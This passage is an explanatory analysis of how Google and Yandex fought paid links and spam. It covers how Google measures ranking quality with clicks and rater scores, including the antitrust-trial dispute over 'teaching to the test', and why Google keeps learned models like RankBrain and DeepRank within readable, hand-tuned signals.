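A longer demotion makes both effects stronger. If it lasts two years and costs $16,000, Google needs to catch only about 35% of buyers to deter the established shop, but the honest shop's expected loss doubles to $4,800. Google can also misjudge an honest shop's links when nobody has attacked it. The shop then loses the full $8,000 under the shorter demotion, but only the value of the wrongly ignored links if Google's policy is to ignore suspect links.

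By 2016 Google presumably caught a larger share of bad links than in 2012, which would have made ignoring them more attractive. Google publishes no detection rates, so nobody outside the company can put real numbers into these formulas. The example also assumes that buyers work out their chances and act on them, but Yandex found that many did not.

### Yandex tries both

Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, handled about 62% of the country's searches in 2014. Russian Search News reported that, by Yandex's own analysis, 74% of the links on Russian sites were paid. In December 2013 Yandex announced that it would stop counting links for some commercial searches in the Moscow region, and it began in March 2014. The first sectors included clothes, property, tourism, legal services and SEO itself (Atkins-Krüger, *Yandex Begins Purging Links From Its Rankings For Some Moscow Verticals*). Yandex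 planned to rely more on how people behaved on websites.

Paid links no longer helped a site rank for these searches, whether or not Yandex detected them. In the example above, a buyer would lose the whole $1,000 every time, so buying should have collapsed. Schwartz's *Yandex To Bring Back Links To Their Ranking Algorithm* reports that it had fallen by only 16% a year later, while Russian Search News quotes the figure as 14%. Alexander Sadovsky, Yandex's head of search, said that at this rate paid links would take five years or more to disappear. He considered the new ranking "quite successful technologically" and blamed SEO specialists for buying links "through sheer habit".

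Habit probably isn't the whole explanation, because many buyers may have been acting sensibly. Yandex had stopped counting links only for certain searches in one region, so links could still help a business in other searches and regions, and on Google. Kurmakaeva (2015), in *Minusinsk*, warned owners who were removing links to satisfy Yandex that they might lose positions on Google's Russian site. Search Engine Journal also noted that Yandex hadn't reported whether searchers were any happier without links.

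In May 2015 Yandex brought links back into its ranking for all searches and added an algorithm called Minusinsk to penalize sites that bought them. It warned a first group of sites about a month ahead. About 37% removed their paid links, and the other 63% lost an average of 20 positions, Kurmakaeva reports. Over the first year Yandex demoted 7,103 sites, and about 5,705 of them got the penalty lifted by cutting back their links, according to SEO Russia's *Yandex Minusinsk algorithm is out for SEO links*. More than 40,000 sites reduced their paid links because they were at risk of demotion, and 18,000 largely or completely stopped using them.

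So for every site that Yandex punished, more than five others cut back, a much clearer response than it had got by ignoring links. The comparison is still rough, because the first figure is a percentage of paid links while the later ones are counts of sites, and because Yandex had also sent out warnings and restored the value of good links. No matching figure shows how far the total number of paid links fell after the penalty.

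Yandex lifts the restriction automatically once enough of the links are gone, usually after one to several months. Yandex tells site owners in *The “Minusinsk” algorithm* that sites that stop using paid links lose no significant traffic, but Russian Search News reports that sites don't get their old positions back.

Yandex claims in *Use of SEO links for promotion (Minusinsk)* that it ruled out attacks by competitors when it designed the algorithm. According to Russian Search News, the algorithm looks for paid links that have accumulated steadily and stayed up for a long time, because attackers tend to buy links in short bursts. A patient attacker could presumably imitate a regular buyer, but would have to keep paying for months. Yandex hasn't published figures on how often it gets this wrong.

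In September 2015 Yandex also penalised several hundred sites that sold links, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Yandex Slaps Link Sellers* (2015) reports. Penalising sellers is safer than demoting buyers, because a site chooses which links it publishes, and a rival would usually have to hack the site to make it look like a seller.

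## Clicks and human ratings: when a ranking system is tuned to its own test

Link buyers and content farms corrupted Google's signals from outside. A measure can also become unreliable without an attack, because the company that relies on it adjusts its system to score well. Google judges its results mainly by searchers' clicks and by ratings from paid assessors. It uses both to build its ranking system and to test it. At the 2023 antitrust trial, the Justice Department's expert argued that this overlap had made Google's lead over Microsoft's Bing look larger than it was.

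### Navboost's table of past clicks

Google engineer Eric Lehman told colleagues on a slide, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." He explained in his notes that Google hardly looked at documents beyond some basics and instead watched how people reacted to them, on the theory that a page past searchers had liked would probably suit the next searcher.

Navboost applies this idea to web results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of the January 2025 call with Pandu Nayak, it is a lookup table that holds counts of what people did with each page after each query. The system can look up the pages people chose for a query, or the queries that led people to a page.

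Google keeps separate click counts for different places and for phones and desktop computers. A 2014 Google newsletter, which a government lawyer read to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows why. Desktop users who typed "norton pub" meant the Norton publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub called Norton. The phone users' clicks favoured a pub in Rochester, New York, which was little use to anyone elsewhere. Splitting the counts by location helps, but it leaves fewer clicks in each count.

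Until 2017 Navboost covered 18 months of clicks. Google then cut this to 13 months, because it found no meaningful loss of quality in its tests and the smaller table was quicker to process. Nayak described this as diminishing returns from more data.

A table of past clicks is no help with a page that is new, has just changed or rarely appears in results. It also favours old pages, which have had longer to collect clicks. Google's Glue system extends Navboost to images, videos and everything else on the results page, and also counts hovers, scrolls and swipes. For news, Google uses a faster version called Instant Glue, which covers only the last 24 hours and runs about ten minutes behind. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) reproduces one of Google's own examples. The query "nice pictures" normally suggests that someone wants attractive photographs, but on the day of the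 attack in Nice, France, most people wanted news from the city. Instant Glue could detect this from users' behaviour that day and suppress the usual block of images.

### What a click is worth

Google can't tell from a click alone whether a page was good. According to Google's internal talk *Logging & Ranking*, if somebody clicks three results for one query, all three were probably bad. To interpret such behaviour, Google starts with a small amount of "ground truth", such as human ratings, and looks for patterns in how people respond to good and bad results. It can then apply those patterns to billions of searches that nobody has rated. But if the raters misjudge some kind of page, Google may misread the clicks on it too.

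People also click the first result partly because it comes first, which distorted Google's early click signal. Nayak's example was the query "currency conversion". The first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, yet it would keep getting more clicks, and those clicks would keep it in first place.

A Google engineer changed the calculation to allow for position. The public notes black out the formula, but a simple version would be

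$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{clicks received}}{\text{clicks expected at that position}}$$

Suppose that first results usually get 30 clicks per 100 showings and second results get 15. Page A appears first 1,000 times and gets 300 clicks, and page B appears second 1,000 times and gets 200. Dividing each page's clicks by the number expected for its position gives A a score of 1.0 (300/300) and B a score of 1.33 (200/150), so B scores higher even though A got more clicks.

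This correction needs care because pages in first place are usually better than pages in second, so some of the difference between 30 and 15 clicks reflects quality rather than position.

### Why Google doesn't just predict clicks

Nayak objected to simply predicting clicks because they are a poor proxy, even when nobody manipulates them. According to an internal Google presentation called "Unified Click Prediction", which Search Engine Land transcribed, a system that showed people whatever they wanted to click would promote click-bait and pornography and demote official pages. It would also promote genuinely appealing pages that didn't answer the query.

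However, the same presentation describes clicks as close to the goal. It proposes predicting what people will click, boosting those results, and then patching problems with quality and relevance. It adds that Google had "done this for years". So Google did predict clicks, and Nayak's account depends on the word "simply".

Clicks were attractive because they provided far more data than human ratings. The presentation compares about 100 billion clicks with about a million ratings. In one of its examples, some people whose queries began with "dr" were looking for a vet, but pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title ranked too low for them. Google's 15,000 rated queries included a couple of relevant examples, while the click data included about a million.

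More data doesn't fix a poor proxy, though. Nayak testified that page quality was slightly "anticorrelated" with clicks. When Google slightly improved the quality of the pages it showed, its experiments on real users tended to come out worse. If Google demotes click-bait, people click less, so the results look worse when measured by clicks even though they have improved.

### Raters and the IS score

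To avoid depending on clicks, Google hires people around the world, about 16,000 at the time of the trial, to judge its results. These quality raters study a public handbook of some 160 pages and take a test on it. They then judge, as a typical user would, how well each result answers a query and how reliable it is.

Outsiders can read the handbook, but they can't easily influence the ratings, because raters see only the queries and results that Google sends them. Clicks are easier to manipulate, since a spammer can run software that clicks a link thousands of times.

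Google combines the judgements into its main measure of quality, the Information Satisfaction or IS score, which runs from 0 to 100. Nayak estimated that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would cost about half a point. The version at issue in the trial, IS4@5, covers the top five items on the page, including images and other special features. The second item gets half the weight of the first, the third gets a third, and so on. If Google takes a weighted average of the ratings $r_1$ to $r_5$, the score is

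$$\text{IS} = \frac{r_1 + \frac{r_2}{2} + \frac{r_3}{3} + \frac{r_4}{4} + \frac{r_5}{5}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5}}$$

The first item then makes up 44% of the score, and the fourth and fifth together make up 20%. This weighting seems sensible because people look at the top first, but it can hide changes lower down. If images and videos fill the first three places and the two web pages below them each get 10 points worse, the score falls by only 2 points.

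### From a new idea to a launch

An engineer with an idea for a better ranking first tests it on Google's stock of rated queries. Raters judge each result without regard to its position, so Google can reuse the rating when the new ranking moves the page, and the engineer gets a new IS score almost immediately.

If the idea looks promising, raters may compare the old and new results side by side. This is slower, because people have to look at both versions for every query, but can detect finer differences. Douglas Oard, the University of Maryland professor who testified for the Justice Department, compared it to judging Olympic divers. Judges often give different scores to the same dive but can usually agree on which of two dives was better (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023)).

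Google then tries many changes on real searchers, often by interleaving two rankings into one list. Nayak didn't describe the exact method, but a common one is to alternate between the rankings, each time adding the highest result that isn't already in the list. Suppose the old ranking is A, B, C and the new one is C, D, A. The list takes A from the old ranking, C from the new, B from the old and D from the new, so the searcher sees A, C, B, D. A click on C or D counts for the new ranking. Each searcher compares the two rankings without knowing it, so it doesn't matter if some people click more than others.

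Google's live tests count "long clicks", presumably those where the searcher stays on the page for a while, and adjust for each result's position. Live tests need more approval than tests on stored ratings because a bad idea can affect real searches. Google tested the 2017 cut to Navboost's data on random traffic, in a side-by-side comparison and in an interleaved live test.

Google also compared changes in IS score with how much people used search, and found that they used it more when the score was higher. The relationship was linear over the range Google tested, but its analysts warned that it might not hold for larger changes. The public record doesn't include the size of the effect.

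### Teaching to the test

The IS score became evidence in the trial because the two sides disagreed about why Google's results were better than Bing's. The government thought Google's much larger store of user data was an important reason. To test this, Google's expert, Edward Fox, had Google freeze a copy of its search engine and retrain six components on less user data, an amount meant to represent what Bing had. The IS score fell by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. By Google's measurements, its lead over Bing was 3.924 points, so the loss of data seemed to explain only about 3% of that lead.

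Oard replied that the experiment understated the effect of the data, partly because it left out many components that use the data. Oard also said that Google's lead over Bing was overstated, partly because of "teaching to the test". Google had tuned several parts of its ranking on the same kind of ratings that it used to compare itself with Bing, and Bing had not. Oard's evidence came from Google's own descriptions of the six retrained components, three of which (RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed BERT) are machine-learning models.

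| Component | How Google used ratings to tune it |
|---|---|
| Navboost | chose settings that gave the highest IS ratings |
| RankBrain | fine-tuned the model on IS ratings |
| DeepRank | fine-tuned the model on IS ratings |
| QBST (finds the terms that matter for a query) | trained its contribution to the ranking on ratings |
| Term weighting | trained its contribution to the ranking on ratings |
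| RankEmbed BERT | trained on ratings along with documents, queries and clicks |

To see why this could inflate Google's lead, suppose a search engine's score is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{IS} = Q + B$$

Here $Q$ is how useful the results really are, and $B$ is what the engine gains or loses because raters' tastes differ from users' needs. The measured lead is then

$$(Q_{\text{Google}} - Q_{\text{Bing}}) + (B_{\text{Google}} - B_{\text{Bing}})$$

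Tuning on ratings raises $Q$ when the raters are right and $B$ when they are wrong. For example, if raters give new pages too little credit, a system tuned on their ratings will learn to rank new pages too low, which raises its score but leaves its users worse off. Bing has never been able to tune on these raters' judgments, so part of the gap may exist because Google has.

Testing on new queries would catch a system that had memorised the answers to old ones, but it wouldn't solve this, because the new ratings would come from the same kind of people following the same handbook. Oard compared the problem to a bathroom scale that is always two pounds off. Weighing yourself again doesn't help, but you can correct the reading if you know how far off the scale is.

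Nobody at the trial seems to have known how large this effect was. Oard gave two other reasons to think the lead was overstated. Google had its raters judge results as they appear on phones, although a 2020 Google document described Google as only "comparable to Bing" on desktop computers. And when Google collected Bing's results for comparison in 2020, it didn't give Bing the searcher's location, so Bing's local results looked worse than they should have.

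Google's lawyer challenged the last of these. Fox had reported that Google had since fixed its problems with collecting Bing's pages. Oard thought Fox meant a different problem, but conceded having no calculation of how much the missing locations would change the 3.9-point gap. The lawyer then asked whether a test with raters was likely to show a bigger gap than a test on live traffic. Oard told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that no one could say in advance which would be larger. That answer fits poorly with the teaching-to-the-test argument, because if Google's tuning had inflated its score with raters, a live test should show a smaller gap, unless something raters can't measure made up the difference.

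Google's study of search usage is better evidence that tuning did more than please the raters, because people used search more when the IS score went up. But the study compared Google with itself, so it can't show how much of Google's lead over Bing was real.

Oard was probably right about the direction of the error, because it follows from how Google trained its system. But the error may not have mattered, since Google could have lost a point or two of its measured 3.9-point lead and still been well ahead. By Nayak's estimate, 3.9 points is worth nearly eight times as much as Wikipedia, and Oard agreed that users would notice a gap of that size if the figure were correct.

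### What raters miss

Google knew about several of the raters' blind spots. Oard's slides quote internal documents from 2018 and 2021, which warned that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge how popular anything is. The documents also warned that raters don't always pay enough attention to how fresh a page is, or know what was happening at the time of the search.

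Raters also have only a few minutes to understand a topic that a user may have known for years. The government's lawyer used the example of hanging a 500-pound picture. An experienced installer would want advanced advice, while a rater might prefer a simple list of steps. Nayak replied that raters are supposed to represent the typical user, who has never hung anything that heavy. That is reasonable for a general search engine, but it means the IS score can rise while specialists get worse results.

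Clicks can make up for some of these weaknesses, and ratings can make up for some of the weaknesses of clicks.

| Type of page | Clicks | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Click-bait | too favourable | usually low |
| Today's news | adjust within minutes | often too low |
| Technical answer | useful if enough specialists search | unreliable |
| Good page that never appears in results | none | none, unless an experiment brings it up |
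| Convincing page with bad advice | probably too favourable | probably too favourable |

The last two rows are the most worrying because neither measure shows a problem. A magazine's recommendation of an air purifier it never tested could easily belong in the bottom row. A reader clicks on it, stays to read it and leaves satisfied, and a rater with only a few minutes sees a well-written page from a famous publisher. If clicks and ratings are both good, Google has no obvious reason to look further.

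Agreement between clicks and ratings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Google uses ratings to interpret clicks and trains its ranking system on both. According to U.S. Department of Justice notes of the February 2025 call with HJ Kim, Google fits most of its signals to data that include clicks and raters' labels. Search Engine Roundtable (2025), citing a court document, reports that Google trains RankEmbed BERT on 70 days of search logs plus raters' scores.

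When the measures disagree, a person has to decide which one to trust. For click-bait, Google's managers trusted the raters over the live tests because they already had a view of what good search results were. A 2021 document in Oard's slides told staff that the IS score was only "an approximation of user utility", and that they should use other metrics to help them look for real value to users.

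Google had four other main metrics in 2016: page quality, side-by-side comparisons, live experiments and freshness. Search Engine Land reports that Google used all of them both to develop signals and to approve launches, so it doesn't seem to have kept any purely as a check. Side-by-side comparisons are probably the hardest to tune a ranking system to, because raters have to judge every new version from scratch, but this also makes them too slow for most experiments.

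## Adding machine learning to ranking without losing the ability to fix it

Three of the components that Google tuned on raters' scores (RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed BERT) are machine-learning models whose workings nobody can fully explain. Google kept such models out of web ranking until 2015. It has since let them influence the order of results, but has kept most of the ranking in formulas that engineers can read, which lets them find out why a bad page reached the top and correct the problem.

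### The ranker that Google kept in reserve

Google had a learned ranker, a program that learns from examples how to order pages, years before it relied on one. KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008) relays a blog post in which Anand Rajaraman quoted Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. At the time, Google still ordered its results with a formula its engineers wrote by hand. The learned ranker ran in parallel and gave very similar results, but Google didn't fully trust it, partly because it might make catastrophic errors on searches it had never seen.

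Rajaraman found this surprising, since Google had so much data to learn from. But tests on a sample of searches can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a ranker goes badly wrong on one search in 100,000, and engineers test it on 15,000 queries. The chance that the sample contains even one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{15{,}000} \approx 0.14$$

At a billion searches a day, roughly what Google handled in 2011, the same fault would spoil 10,000 searches daily.

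Running two rankers in parallel helps only a little with this. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, recommends running the old and new models on the same queries and looking at those where the results differ most. That reveals disagreements only within the sample. Another approach is to pay people to hunt for failures. In the experiments described in *Beat the Machine*, people earned more for submitting examples that the model got more badly wrong. They found more errors than the usual methods did, and many more cases where the model was confident but wrong.

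Hand-written formulas fail on unfamiliar searches too. Pandu Nayak testified that things "reliably" went wrong in his early years at Google. Engineers insisted on understanding their ranking functions so they could trace each failure to its cause. They let software choose some of the numbers inside those functions, as long as people could still read the resulting functions.

Google was willing to use machine learning outside web ranking. By 2010 it had a system called Seti that sorted items into two classes and could learn from hundreds of billions of examples. Google Research's *Lessons learned developing a practical large scale machine learning system* calls it one of the company's most widely used classifiers. But in web ranking, a learned model that gave very similar results to the existing system offered little benefit for the extra risk.

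### What RankBrain and DeepRank added

By 2015 the learned models had become much better than the formulas at some searches. That October, Google revealed it was using RankBrain, which it called its third most important signal, but declined to say more, according to Bruce Clay's *RankBrain*. Nayak testified that RankBrain improved search more than any other single launch he could remember.

RankBrain represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If it has learned that a page suits one query, it can predict that the page also suits a query using a synonym. Navboost, Google's table of past clicks, can't do this, and it has little or no data on rare queries. So RankBrain was especially useful on unusual searches, the kind on which Norvig's colleagues had been afraid to trust a learned model.

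Google's engineers had designed RankBrain's network and knew how training adjusted it, but they couldn't say exactly what it had learned or why it ranked one page above another. Paul Haahr, who had worked at Google for 14 years, said while taking questions at a search conference in March 2016, "We understand how it works but not as much what it's doing" (quoted in Bruce Clay's *How Google Works*, 2016). Collins adds in *Q&A with Paul Haahr, Ranking Engineer at Google, SMX West 2016* (2016) that RankBrain received only some of the signals and combined them in its own way. The following year Haahr wrote that problems with explaining such systems came up "at work every day", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves* (2017).

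RankBrain also treated a query as a loose collection of words, so "dog bites man" looked much like "man bites dog". DeepRank, which came later, processes each word in the context of the others. It uses BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. Nayak's example was the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Before DeepRank, Google returned a reasonable page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it returned a government page on whether a friend or relative can collect a patient's medicine, which is what the searcher wanted to know.

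It would be difficult to write a formula by hand that accounts for how much "for someone" matters in that query. But it was also difficult to say exactly what DeepRank had learned. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it was something about language and probably something about the world, but that he would be "hard-pressed" to be more precise.

According to an internal presentation from 2019, Google was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning, the family of methods behind all three models. The reason given was "Still a black box, various protections to limit model". Nayak agreed with this when the government's lawyer read it out in 2023. He said that giving such a system control of the whole ranking would be risky for any company because "it makes it very hard to control".

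### Signals with readable curves

Google instead feeds the learned models' scores into a larger formula, which weighs them against other signals. Most of those other signals are hand-crafted: engineers choose each signal's formula and can read and adjust its settings. In the February 2025 call, Google engineer HJ Kim said that engineers look at the data, pick a curve, and decide where its threshold should be, according to notes that the U.S. Department of Justice filed as an exhibit.

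The curve is often a sigmoid, which is shaped like a flattened S:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

Here $x$ is the raw measurement, $m$ is the midpoint, where the score is one half, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. One of Google's basic signals concerns how long people stay on a page before they return to the results. With invented settings of $m = 30$ seconds and $k = 0.2$, a page where people typically stay 10 seconds scores 0.02, a 30-second page scores 0.5, and a 50-second page scores 0.98, after which longer stays add almost nothing.

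If engineers found this curve unfair to pages that answer a question quickly, they could move the midpoint to 15 seconds. The 10-second page would then score 0.27. The engineers would know which setting they had changed and could work out its effect on any page's score for this signal.

Kim said that engineers fit most curves to data but sometimes pick the midpoint by eye. Fitting a curve is a simple form of machine learning, but it produces a few numbers that a person can read. It also needs relatively little data. According to an internal presentation quoted by Search Engine Land, a million ratings were more than enough to tune Google's curves, whereas Nayak agreed in court that Google could not train RankBrain on ratings alone.

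Google first uses links from other pages (anchors), the words on the page (body) and clicks, known as the ABC signals, to compute a topicality score, which measures how well the page fits the query. It then combines this score with Navboost, page quality and other top-level signals to produce the final score. Engineers worked on the topicality score constantly until about 2020.

Keeping relevance and quality separate proved useful. Haahr said in 2016 that Google's relevance metrics had kept rising between 2009 and 2011, while people complained about content farms, whose articles were relevant but not good. Bruce Clay reports that Google responded by developing a separate metric for quality. With two scores, an engineer can spot a page that is relevant but poor, which a single blended score would hide.

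### Tracing a bad result

Nayak's debugging window shows how much each top-level signal contributed to a page's total. Suppose somebody searches for "how to descale a kettle", and a spam page ranks above a good page from a repair charity. The figures below are invented, and Google uses more signals, but the arithmetic follows Google's sum of logarithms.

| Signal | Good page | Spam page | Spam page's lead |
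|---|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| Text of incoming links | 1.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Past clicks | 1.4 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Page quality | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Learned model | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **7.1** | **7.6** | **+0.5** |

The spam page loses on clicks, quality and the learned model, and is almost level on words. It wins because of links. If the link signal is half the logarithm (to base 10) of the number of links that use the query's words, then the good page has 100 such links and the spam page has 100,000:

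$$0.5 \times \log_{10} 100 = 1.0, \qquad 0.5 \times \log_{10} 100{,}000 = 2.5$$

An engineer could cap the signal so that links beyond the first 1,000 add nothing. No page can then get more than 1.5 from it. The spam page's total falls to 6.6 and the good page's stays at 7.1, so the good page ranks above the spam page again.

The cap also affects honest pages. A famous manufacturer's page with 10,000 such links would drop from 2.0 to 1.5 on this signal and might rank lower in some other search. The engineer therefore has to test the cap on thousands of sample queries before launching it. But the effect is fairly easy to predict, because only pages with more than 1,000 of these links can lose points.

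Google also designs each signal to push a page's rank in only one direction. A cap preserves this, because extra links may stop helping a page but never lower its rank. If the engineer instead made the score fall once a page had more than 1,000 links, a rival could push down an honest page by buying links to it. Some site owners believed this was happening after Penguin.

Kim said Google had adjusted how signals respond to extreme cases like these, sometimes after press attention. The examples are blacked out in the public version of the notes.

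### If one model gave only the total

Now suppose a single learned model had produced the same two totals, 7.1 and 7.6, with no breakdown. The engineer would know the order was wrong but not which feature of the spam page caused the error.

An engineer can investigate by changing the page and scoring it again. If removing the links lowers the score by 1.5, the links are probably the cause. But a learned model can respond to combinations of features. Removing the links might lower the score by 0.2, and rewriting the title might also lower it by 0.2, while doing both lowers it by 1.5. In that case neither feature is the cause by itself, and a model with thousands of inputs has far too many combinations to try.

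The engineer could also add the two pages to the training data, with the right order marked, and retrain the model. This might fix the kettle query, but it could also change the results for unrelated searches. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* warns that deep models can reach a different solution each time they are trained, so it's hard to tell whether a change in results is meaningful or random. The guide recommends starting with simpler models, which are easier to debug.

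Learned systems can also hide a fault by adapting to it. The same guide describes a data table at Google's Play app store that nobody had updated for six months. The system kept working reasonably well, so nobody noticed. Refreshing the table raised the app install rate by 2%.

Google could still block the spam page by hand, but that would leave every other page that used the same trick.

### Limiting what a learned model can do

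In Google's mixed design, the learned model has its own row in the table. If the model's score had put the spam page on top, the engineer would at least know which component to examine, and could give it less weight. The 2019 presentation doesn't specify the "protections" that limited the model. A simple one would be a cap on its contribution. If the model could raise or lower a page's score by at most 0.5 points, it could change the gap between two pages by at most 1 point, so it couldn't overturn a lead of 1.5 points on the other signals.

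RankBrain also adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages, so even if it fails completely on a strange query, it can only put those pages in a bad order. It can't promote a page that other signals ranked 5,000th. This limits the damage from the catastrophic errors that worried Google in 2008, although the worst of the 30 pages may still be much worse than the best.

RankEmbed is an exception, because it also helps choose which pages Google considers. It turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, then scores the page by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. This is very fast, and it finds relevant pages that don't contain the query's words. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of the January 2025 call, Nayak said RankEmbed worked well for common queries but could perform poorly for rare ones. At the trial, however, Nayak had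 said RankEmbed BERT, the later version, was particularly good for rare queries. Nayak may have been describing different versions. In either case, RankEmbed adds only a few pages, and the other signals still score them.

eDeepRank tries to make the learned model's own row readable. Kim described it as a system that takes signals from a language model and splits them into components "to make them more transparent", but didn't know much about the details. Nayak said that Google had found it could break DeepRank's output into signals that resembled the traditional ones, and that combining these with the traditional signals gave better results than before. So Google may not have had to give up quality to get a more readable score.

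The public notes don't explain how the splitting works. Suppose DeepRank gave the spam page 2.9 points, and eDeepRank divided these into 2.4 for relevance and 0.5 for quality. The engineer would know that the model had overrated the page's relevance, and could reduce that part alone, but still wouldn't know why the model had scored its relevance so high. And if the breakdown only approximated the model's score, some of the error could be in the part left over.

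After all the scoring, programs called "twiddlers" can rearrange the selected results. The notes give only this brief definition. According to Bruce Clay, Haahr said that Google grouped pages from the same site and checked for duplicates at this late stage, and twiddlers may do similar work. A limit of two results per site, for instance, is much simpler to apply to a finished list than to build into each page's score, because it depends on the other pages in the list.

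Late adjustments are a convenient way to fix a learned model's mistakes without retraining it. But they can't bring back a good page that the system discarded earlier. And as engineers add more rules, it becomes harder to tell whether a page's position is due to its score, a rule, or two rules that interact.

### Why spam detection was different

Google was much more willing to let a learned system detect spam. In its guidance on spam updates, Google describes SpamBrain as its "AI-based spam-prevention system" and says it improves the system from time to time to catch more spam and new kinds of spam. Google hasn't said how well its engineers can trace SpamBrain's decisions.

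Google also doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it trusts learned systems more in detection than in ranking. The closest it comes is in its *Rules of Machine Learning*, which calls quality ranking "a fine art" and spam filtering "a war", and advises engineers to keep the two apart. Spammers copy whatever features the ranking rewards, so the features that identify spam keep changing, and engineers may have to retrain a learned filter every day or even more often. A team that had to design and test a new curve for each trick would always be behind. The guide also recommends removing spam from the quality ranker's training examples, so that the ranker is trained to judge pages published in good faith. The guide's examples come from other Google products, but its reasoning also applies to web search.

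Detection is also easier than ranking to control without understanding the model. A spam classifier can give each site a probability of being spam, and Google can choose how high that probability must be before it acts. If there are 100 million honest sites and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000, it makes 100,000 mistakes. A higher threshold that wrongly flags one in 100,000 would cut this to 1,000, but would let more spam through. Engineers can measure this trade-off on sites that people have already checked and use the results to choose the threshold, even if they can't say why the classifier flagged any particular site. A ranker can't leave uncertain cases alone in this way, because it has to put every result somewhere in the order.

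A learned detector may also be harder for spammers to work out. If Google penalised every site with more than 1,000 suspicious links, spammers could find the limit by experiment and stay under it. A classifier that weighs many features together has no such obvious limit, though spammers can still test it by trial and error.

Another, less flattering explanation is that Google had less reason to insist on readable decisions in spam detection than in ranking. When ranking goes wrong, searchers see a bad result and may complain. When spam detection wrongly removes a good site, most searchers never know it existed, and the harm falls on its owner. Google's quality tests measure the results people see, so a missing small site will hardly affect them unless the pages that replace it are noticeably worse. Yet a detection mistake can remove a business from search, while a ranking mistake may only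 move a page down a few places.

### Bing's heavier use of machine learning

Kim thought readable signals gave Google a big advantage over Bing, because Google's engineers could go straight to the signal responsible when something went wrong. According to Kim, Microsoft had used machine learning to build systems so complex that its engineers found it hard to know what to fix, and deep learning had made this worse.

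More than 90% of Microsoft's Bing search relied on machine learning by 2019, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2019). Frédéric Dubut, who worked on Bing, said that a company using such a model had to be "comfortable with a model that *will* get it wrong occasionally". He thought machine learning was unsuitable for tasks that needed perfect accuracy, but evidently considered occasional mistakes acceptable in search.

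That position is reasonable, because a learned system that makes fewer mistakes overall could be better for searchers than a readable one, even if each mistake takes longer to fix. If the readable system gets 4% of searches wrong and engineers later fix a quarter of those, 3% stay wrong. A learned system that gets 2% wrong and never improves would still do better. Readability is more valuable when people are attacking the system, because an unfixed mistake attracts more spammers and the learned system's error rate may rise above 2%.

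Google's raters scored its results well above Bing's, but this is weak evidence that readable signals were the reason. Google had far more user data and had tuned its ranking on the same kind of ratings. In a 2024 filing, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that Google's contracts kept competitors from reaching a large enough scale, and that this lowered the quality of their results. A smaller search engine might also choose machine learning because it has less click data to fill a table like Navboost's, and a model that generalises across queries can make up for some of the gaps.

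Neither company has published how long it takes to trace and correct a bad result, or how often the correction causes new problems, though these figures would be the most useful evidence. Kim's view of Bing came from a competitor, and Nayak conceded in court that he could only guess at the details of Microsoft's system.

### Control or cost?

Google had legal reasons to emphasise how readable its signals were. James Allan, the expert who listened to both Kim and Nayak in early 2025, was working for Google while the court decided what data the company should have to share. *Judge Told Data Would Let Rivals Mimic Google Search* (Perlman, 2025) reports that an academic testifying for Google said competitors could use the data to reverse-engineer its search engine. Kim's description supported that argument, because simple curves with clear thresholds are easier to copy than a huge neural network.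 The judge later relied on Allan's testimony about other details of Google's quality signals, according to *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* (PPC Land, 2025).

Kim's description also seems slightly oversimplified. He names RankBrain and DeepRank as the exceptions to hand-crafting, but Nayak listed RankEmbed as one of Google's main signals trained with a language model. The phrase "almost every signal" also doesn't show how much each signal affects the ranking. If Google had 100 signals and three learned ones decided the order of most closely matched pages, 97% of the signals would be readable but much of the ranking would not.

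Still, Google probably didn't invent this account for the trial. Norvig's remarks from 2008, Haahr's from 2016 and the internal presentation from 2019 all describe Google using learned models while worrying about what it couldn't see inside them.

This worry may not have been the main reason for the design. Nayak agreed that cost was one reason RankBrain ran on so few pages, and said that large models were very hard to run at Google's scale in under a second. The 2019 presentation's second reason for not handing over the ranking was that deep learning didn't scale as well as traditional methods. Eric Lehman wrote in an email quoted by Search Engine Land that Google's stores of past behaviour were much larger than any machine-learning model of the time and held a lot of seemingly crucial knowledge. Google might therefore have limited its learned models in much the same way even if it had understood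 them perfectly.

The distinction matters because computing gets cheaper and models get better, but running a large model faster doesn't make it easier to understand. By January 2025 Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with language models taking a more prominent role in finding pages, ranking them and presenting the results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice notes, computing time was one consideration in that work. If cost limited the learned models to a short list of results, cheaper computing would remove the limit. If Google wants engineers to still be able to trace a bad result, it will have to design the new system to allow that. eDeepRank is the only attempt at this that the two engineers described.

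## Secrecy as a defence: leaks and court-ordered disclosure

Curves with clear thresholds help Google's engineers trace the cause of a bad result, but a spammer who knew the thresholds could stay just inside them. Google therefore keeps most of the workings secret, though it publishes its rules. Two leaks and an antitrust ruling have exposed some of these workings to outsiders, providing some evidence of what the secrecy protects.

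### What Google publishes and what it hides

Google argues that describing its specific techniques for fighting spam would weaken them and make search less useful. Instead, it publishes its spam policies, a starter guide to SEO and the handbook for its quality raters. It also announces major updates, usually with start and finish dates.

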